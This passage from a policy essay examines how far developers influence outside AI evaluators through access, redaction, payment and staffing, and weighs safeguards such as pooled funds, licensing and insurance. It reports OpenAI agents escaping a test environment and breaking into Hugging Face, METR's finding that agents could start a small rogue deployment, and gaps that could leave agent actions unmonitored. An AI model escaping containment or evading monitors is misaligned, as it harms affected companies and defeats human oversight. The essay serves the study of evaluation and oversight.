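These findings make it unlikely that CAISI simply reports whatever suits American companies, but they don't rule out a smaller bias in its choice of fields, comparison models or settings. A second government with less at stake could help check for such a bias, and in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

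The two institutes tested K3 before Moonshot published the model's files, and the way the company hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for the other models.

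## Evaluators chosen, admitted or paid by the developer

Moonshot limited the tests of Kimi K3 just by the way it hosted the model. Evaluators who work inside OpenAI or Anthropic depend on the company for much more than hosting. Both companies promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. The agreements made since then leave the developer considerable influence, whether or not it pays the evaluators.

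### What a developer controls besides payment

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models remotely, by sending them prompts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that remote tests reveal little about how a developer uses AI in its own research, or whether its staff would notice an AI agent misbehaving there. To find out, evaluators need access to the company's logs, documents and employees. The company decides whom to admit and for how long, which version of a model they see, which questions they may pursue, whom they may interview and what they may publish. Any of these decisions can change the findings, even if the company never asks the evaluator to edit the report.

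The version a tester receives matters because developers keep improving a model until its release, and often have stronger models that they haven't released. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. A tester who saw only the early versions might have underestimated the product. Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR later arrived at 1.9, because it also had data on unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The correction is small compared with METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), but outsiders without that data could not have made it.

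The scope of an assessment can mislead readers even if the evaluator is completely free within it. Suppose a developer has trained five models and lets an evaluator examine one. She may truthfully report that she found no deception in that model, and readers may take this as a finding about the company.

### Dependence without payment

METR takes no payment for its evaluations beyond free use of the models (METR's *Featured Research*), and it doesn't need the developers' money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still depends on OpenAI for access to any model that only OpenAI has.

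In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was unusually frank about how this dependence affected an evaluation. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could silently withdraw at any time.

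Silent withdrawal can bias a set of reports even if each one is accurate. Suppose 20 companies join such a project and ten have a serious problem. If half of those ten leave after reading METR's private report about them, the public will see 15 companies, five of which have a serious problem. The share will appear to be a third when it is really half. METR's report names four companies, and readers can't tell whether another took part and withdrew.

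METR stands by its conclusions, but it also says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Careful authors drop weak claims of every kind, but if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, its report would favor the companies, much as an expert's results become biased if she rechecks only the unwelcome ones. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator might have wanted them.

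Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Even without such funding, personal ties and the need for access can create a conflict of interest.

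### The first assessments inside the companies

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer in March 2026, after an Anthropic employee proposed it. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

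Whether an investigator finds anything can depend on having extra days. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a crucial fact, and the team can check 500 a day. The chance of missing all such transcripts is 37 percent after two days (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 5 percent after six. Even with the longer stay, METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

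OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This motive is more public-spirited than keeping a client, since the public also loses if developers stop inviting investigators, but it gives an evaluator the same incentive to soften a report.

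METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff or others accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes when they published their summary in October.

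### The September pledges and Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would follow. He offered evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for them. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House later that month also called for independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

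Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty's evaluators will talk directly with staff, but that many details are still open. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. These investments are not Accenture's fee, so they don't show how much Accenture would lose if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

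Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. It says the work is too urgent to wait for another source of money, and that in the long term funding should come from governments or a common pool.

Accenture has a second stake because it helps its own clients use Claude. In December 2025 the two companies announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it (Anthropic (2025)). On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes embedded evaluators independent. The letter's minimum conditions include having no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture doesn't meet that condition.

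Like Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, Accenture could lose other business as well as its fee. But its conflict is harder to remove. If Accenture tells the public that Claude is unsafe, its clients may stop buying Claude projects from it, even if Anthropic takes the criticism well. Paying Faculty from a common pool would not remove that risk.

Accenture also has reasons to be strict. It advises many businesses that would be angry to learn it had hidden a danger, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Other evaluators may also provide a check. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic was in talks with METR about doing part of the work with METR's own funding. A second evaluator could expose a lenient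 one, as engineers in Gujarat did by repeating auditors' measurements, but only if it examined the same systems and could publish its findings.

### Who controls publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its main sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

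Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. Evaluators Anthropic had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. But with new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic both pays it and can approve its reports, at least at first.

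OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It normally removes confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions. But Reuters saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company with such a contract can control much of the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions, even if it doesn't change the conclusions themselves.

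Trade secrets and evidence of danger often overlap. For example, details of a new training method that makes models improve twice as fast are useful to competitors and to anyone estimating how soon the next dangerous capability will arrive. The rules for handling such information have varied between assessments.

| Assessment | What the developer may remove | What evaluators may tell readers about it |
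|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, February to March 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Sensitive information; the public gets a broad summary of a 61-page private report | They could not disclose redactions on their own authority |
| METR on Anthropic's pace of development, August to October | Non-public information | METR said Anthropic had removed most of its most useful evidence |
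| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

In a study published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR considered both figures very uncertain and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the first. According to Infobae, METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

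Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence" in forming its conclusions. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

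That concern is reasonable, and both parts of his statement can be true. But independent analysts can disagree, as they did in the red-card study, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic had doubts about how to interpret Anthropic's data. Another evaluator independent of Anthropic might therefore not have arrived at a factor of two, and nobody else can attempt the estimate without the evidence.

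### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them openly. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. It said an internal investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI was really dismissing him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

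Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to remaining staff that they too could be fired if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

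OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter to the company. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

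The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, so outsiders can't compare its findings with the employees' accounts. The employees describe conversations that only they and OpenAI witnessed. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later.

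Evaluators may lose information whether OpenAI's dismissals were meant to punish criticism or to enforce a legitimate rule. An employee who knows about a safety failure, but isn't sure the company's rules allow her to mention it, has more reason to say nothing after the dismissals. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this problem, though she might still fear retaliation for some other reason.

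### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It also plans another test of the monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

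METR and Goodfire are in different positions. METR will choose its own priorities within the training run and takes no payment for its evaluations. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays the others. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who want to use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may be harder to influence than most if it rejected that much money to stay independent, but it could become a takeover target again.

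OpenAI offers the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will see relevant code, training data and records, and can test versions of models saved during training, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information that it can't easily provide, or that could endanger security or its intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If Apollo can't see what was withheld, it will find it harder to detect a bad reason for withholding it. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the conditions of its work.

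Apollo may interview only employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage people with something awkward to report from coming forward.

Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning in August, and no document mentions it. OpenAI can then keep the claim out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers can then count the refusal against OpenAI, as in the example of the sellers who withhold a document, but they won't know whether OpenAI is hiding an ignored warning or a harmless trade secret.

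Another important term is a cooling-off period, which temporarily bars someone who has seen one company's secrets from working for a rival. Charnock and colleagues list it among the ways to protect intellectual property, and Reuters reports that the talks covered a ban on evaluators working at two companies at once. It is unclear what OpenAI and the four assessors have agreed on this point.

Such a rule could make evaluators more dependent on developers. If Apollo's team had to wait six months after each four-month assessment, it could do 1.2 assessments a year instead of three, so Apollo would need two and a half times the staff to do the same amount of work. If the team could return to OpenAI during those six months but not go to Anthropic, OpenAI would be its only possible host. A ban on evaluators taking a job with the developer they have just assessed would instead protect their independence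 by removing one reason to please the company.

Several researchers complained that these terms fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to speak to staff. None of the four could read Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message each other (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An evaluator who can search those messages may discover a problem she would not have thought to ask about.

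OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

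Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good picks and is glad that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he says the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. On the evidence so far, he is right about the commitment, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues. OpenAI's announcement instead links the agreements to the White House accord, which asks for less. A restricted first phase can still produce useful findings, and Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step toward broader access.

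OpenAI also has legal reasons to be careful. California sued it in the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anything embarrassing an evaluator writes down could end up in court. Charnock and colleagues recognise that developers may fear legal trouble from assessments, and suggest agreeing in advance on what happens if a court demands an evaluator's records.

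### Whether dependence has biased the findings

Evaluators who depended on developers for access have still criticised them. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's role in Anthropic's own research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

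That criticism didn't end METR's access. Three months later, METR began its study of Anthropic's pace of development, with data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. OpenAI signed its November agreement with METR after METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. These two cases are the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a leading developer and still be invited back. But METR is the best-known organisation in this small field, and excluding it would have attracted attention. A developer could more easily drop a new evaluator with no public reputation.

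If evaluators hired or admitted to attack a developer's monitoring system report vulnerabilities, that is weak evidence of their independence, because the developer wants to know about the vulnerabilities and can announce that it has fixed them. METR's criticism in May is better evidence, because METR said that Anthropic had not made its case. The strongest evidence would be a finding that cost the developer money, for example by delaying a release.

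It is harder to tell whether Anthropic benefited from METR's finding that the company's progress had doubled in speed. The finding alarmed people who worry about self-improving AI, at a time when Amodei was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster. METR does not seem to have looked for the most dramatic figure. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

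Developers do not admit only evaluators who praise them, since some they admitted have published criticism. METR and Redwood have said that concerns about future access affected their choices, so some influence is likely, but we can't tell from the published criticism how much harsher the reports would have been if the evaluators had not needed access.

There appears to be no study that compares paid with unpaid AI evaluations, and it would be hard to do one now. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 0.05 level, a study needs about

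15.7 ÷ *d*²

evaluations in each group. If payment had as large an effect as the largest that Murrie's team found among forensic experts (*d* = 0.85), that would mean about 22 paid and 22 unpaid evaluations. For the smallest of the three clear gaps in that experiment (*d* = 0.55), it would mean about 52 of each. METR has published about ten reports on particular developers or their models in 2026. They cover different questions, and METR did all of them without payment.

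A comparison of paid with unpaid evaluators would also miss any bias that both groups share because both need access. To measure this bias, a researcher could compare evaluators' drafts before and after the developer's comments and count how many changes made the report more favourable to the developer. Some of those changes would correct mistakes, so someone with access to the same evidence would have to judge each one. The drafts already exist, but the developers and evaluators would have to agree to release them.

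## Safeguards proposed or adopted for AI evaluations

OpenAI chose its four assessors itself in November 2026 and negotiated the terms with them. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed general rules to replace such private agreements, and a few are now law. The table matches the main proposals to the four channels through which a developer can influence a result.

| Safeguard | Choice of evaluator | Design | Reporting | Judgement | Tried on AI developers |
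|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence standards such as AEF-1 | Developer chooses | Evaluator controls scope and methods | Evaluator controls presentation | Shareholders stand aside | In existence, but with no measured effect |
| Audits with stated levels of assurance | Standard terms limit shopping | Auditor sets the criteria | Full report goes to the board | Cooling-off periods between jobs | Lowest level only |
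| Embedded assessment with narrow redaction | Developer chooses | Evaluator sees what staff see | Developer removes only sensitive facts | Little change | Short pilots on weaker terms |
| Test questions hidden from the developer | Developer chooses | Developer can't prepare for the questions | No change | No change | One pilot |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Fund chooses | Evaluator files a plan first | Overseer compares report with plan | No client to please | No |
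| Licensed verifiers that developers hire | Developer chooses from a list | Licence sets minimum methods | Little change | Verifier can lose its licence | No results yet |
| Government institutes | Government chooses | Depends on the developer's cooperation | Government decides | No fee, but a political stake | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer chooses an insurer | Insurer decides what to check | Insurer may publish nothing | Insurer pays for its mistakes | No |

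### Minimum standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) lists its main conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally see its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore what they find, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods, and how the results are presented. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites another rule from the Forum's work, that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it.

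A developer that allowed evaluators only one week and a basic harness would probably fail these conditions. But the conditions apply to each evaluation separately, so a developer can admit only evaluators whose earlier tests found few problems, and every evaluation will still meet the standard. Adan and colleagues make the related objection that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has access.

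Adan and colleagues also looked at who controlled the computing power, funding and models in twelve African evaluation projects. Where African researchers designed the evaluation but others controlled these resources, the researchers never had more than partial independence. That result partly follows from the definition, since the study counts an evaluator as independent only if she can continue without her suppliers' approval. Still, an evaluator can control her methods completely and lose the means to use them. METR's free use of developers' models is a resource that others control.

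The rule about shares covers only one financial tie. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also worry about bonuses linked to a developer's performance, heavy reliance on one developer's contracts, and evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. The AI researchers' letter of September 2026 also rules out other significant business with the developer. But even the rule about shares can exclude former employees of developers, who have some of the best skills for this work but often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving.

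Conrad Stosz, the standard's lead author, chairs the Forum and works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. He knows what evaluators need, but evaluators who write their own standard have a reason to leave out rules they would struggle to meet. Developers accept parts of the standard. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts. Agreeing on the scope beforehand makes it harder to drop an unwelcome test later, though it can prevent an evaluator from following up unexpected findings.

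### Audits and deeper access

Readers of an AI evaluation often can't tell how much the evaluator checked and how much was taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state this as one of four assurance levels. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and look at the company more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

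The proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and staff to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or back. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of using the company's. Their findings would lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer held. Expiry matters because leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a developer may release six between annual audits.

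Stating an audit's level does not change who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but their main recommendations would work whether or not the company pays. A company could also advertise a first-level audit to customers who don't know that three higher levels exist. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work or influence if audits became normal.

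Charnock and colleagues propose a parity rule, under which evaluators inside a developer get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should grant it unless it has a specific reason not to, and should tell the evaluator that reason. OpenAI's November terms instead let Apollo interview only approved employees. Such a list requires the evaluator to know whom to ask for, rather than requiring the developer to justify each refusal.

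The same proposal calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would tell readers whether any removal affected her conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. If a serious problem remained, the evaluator would report it to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency.

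A narrow right to redact doesn't help much when the information a developer wants to keep secret is also the evidence, as in METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development. A source familiar with past dealings with developers told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments. One measure under discussion to address developers' concern about leaks would have employees watch evaluators as they work. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for staff to speak frankly to evaluators.

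Two proposals would let selected people check evidence that is redacted from public reports. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Kalkar and colleagues would send full reports to the body that licenses evaluators, and would let an independent arbitrator decide what a developer must hand over. They would also allow evaluators to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

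Letting an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" changes what a developer gains by withholding records. Suppose a developer runs ten AI systems, and the records of nine are clean but the tenth has a serious fault. If the evaluator must pass any developer in which she finds no fault, the developer does best to withhold the tenth system's records. If she can report "insufficient evidence" instead, withholding them no longer earns a pass. Judges reason the same way when they treat a party's silence as a bad sign. The safeguard works only if customers and regulators also treat "insufficient evidence" as a bad sign.

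### Questions the developer cannot see

When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's own service, the developer can read her questions. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 10 percent of a large class of requests, and a test contains 500 of them. The developer sees the 50 failures and trains the model to refuse those 50 requests. On the next run the model scores perfectly, though its behaviour on all other requests has hardly changed. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on her own computers, but developers almost never give outsiders the files that make up their best models.

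*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, while Google kept its model secret. The method relied on hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running, and on an approved list of what the parties could redact from the code. The pilot's technical report, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, sets out what the pilot could not verify and where evaluators still had to trust Google.

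The pilot shows that a test can be run even when both sides keep secrets. It does not affect who gets invited to run a test or what they may publish. Developers also can't point out faults in hidden questions, a drawback that CAISI's private software test had for DeepSeek.

### Who chooses and who pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest a contribution of 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each. If five companies joined, the fund would receive $50 million to $250 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

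A company can stop paying into a voluntary fund if it dislikes the fund's findings. Meta's Oversight Board has some protection against this because Meta can't take back the $130 million it put in trust for the board's first six years. But the board still depends on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that requires companies to contribute in advance.

In their version, evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need. An administrator picks one. The company may object that the evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks the right skills, but it may not pick another. The evaluator earns her fee by completing stages of the plan. The fee doesn't increase if the result is favourable, or if she finds more faults, because that would give her a reason to exaggerate. A separate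 reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.

On paper, this design restricts all four channels more than any other in the table. The plan serves the same purpose as advance registration in medicine, provided that someone compares it with the report. But the American precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support only part of the design. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees for the government to review their trials, but they still commission the trials. Public companies fund the board that oversees auditors while still choosing their own auditors. A closer precedent is a British rule that lets the financial regulator appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. The closest is the experiment in Gujarat, where factories had to accept an auditor they had neither chosen nor paid.

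The fund would also need enough good evaluators to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and that the two groups often share friends, training and ideas about which risks matter. We can calculate how much a shared outlook reduces the value of having several evaluators. Suppose each makes errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of evaluators has errors with correlation *r*. The average of *m* evaluators then has an error of

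√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*).

Averaging the results of five equally accurate evaluators reduces the typical error to 0.45 times that of a single evaluator if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, the error falls only to 0.77, and adding more evaluators with the same correlation can't bring it below 0.71. Having an administrator assign evaluators at random prevents the developer from choosing one, but the assigned evaluator will probably still miss a danger that nearly all evaluators would overlook.

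Kalkar and colleagues want to spend part of the fund on training, new evaluators and shared testing methods. They disclose in a note that two of them organise a project that provides such methods, so they have an interest in this spending. They also acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design don't exist yet.

### Licensed verifiers and government testers

Other proposals would let developers choose their verifier, but only from those that hold a licence. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls such arrangements "regulatory markets". The state sets the safety outcomes, and private organisations compete to certify developers against them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Competing verifiers could keep their standards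 current.

Verifiers would also compete for customers, and a developer may prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Suppose a state licenses five verifiers, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a flawed system. If their mistakes are independent and a developer can try all five, it has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). A licensing body could prevent this by making verifiers report every failed assessment.

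Polls suggest that the public likes the idea of independent verifiers, but the sponsor of one well-known poll also advocates for them. The nonprofit Fathom, the source for the finding that 67 percent of Americans have a positive impression of such verifiers, turned the idea into model legislation and backed a bill in California.

A government institute such as CAISI is not hired by developers and can test competing models in the same way. But it may have a national stake in the results, and a developer can still limit its tests, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Kalkar and colleagues add that political changes, budget limits and salary caps can weaken a government body, and that salary caps are a particular problem when AI companies want to hire the same people.

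Adding governments to a joint test doesn't necessarily add independent checks. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute helped translate test data and later designed tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. If the leading institutes had used a poor harness, the other members might have had no results of their own to compare.

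### Insurance in place of a hired auditor

A verifier collects its fee whether or not its assessment is correct. An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $1 billion if a developer's AI causes a disaster, and estimates the chance at 0.1 percent a year. It would charge a little over $1 million a year. If the true chance is 1 percent, it will lose about $9 million a year on average, so it has a strong reason to investigate before setting the price.

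This approach has worked for machines. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Koivula and Tlaie. It grew into the first TÜV, a name several large German inspection companies still use.

But a boiler explosion harms one site, and insurers can learn from many past explosions. They have no such record for AI disasters on the scale that worries legislators. Even if ten developers operated for five years without a disaster, a risk of up to about 5.8 percent per developer per year could not be ruled out at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). The fair price for the $1 billion policy could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $58 million a year. The calculation also assumes that the developers are independent and their models unchanging, and neither is true. Koivula and Tlaie,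 who would like insurers to reward companies for credible assessments, accept that the global nature of AI risks makes this difficult. Some insurers have already raised the question of excluding AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle that question.

Even with good data, an insurer cares about its own losses rather than the public's. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion accident.

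A developer could shop for insurance, too. If ten insurers make honest, independent estimates of the risk, the lowest estimate will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations too low, and the insurer that made it will probably offer the cheapest policy. Unlike a lenient auditor, that insurer will have to pay the claim if a disaster happens. But if the risk is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing happens in ten years, so its managers could collect premiums for a decade before anyone noticed the mistake. Insurers would also have to hire evaluators from the same small pool, and they have no obvious reason to publish what those evaluators find.

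### What the laws require

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to use outside evaluators. In the safety policies that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also recommends third-party assessments where appropriate. Some governments now go further, but they still let the company choose the evaluator.

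| Law or pledge | Status | Is an outside evaluation compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | Developer |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | Developer, if it wants an evaluation |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; auditors must register by 2029 | No | Whoever orders the audit |
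| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026; pilot scheme | No | Developer, from up to five approved verifiers |
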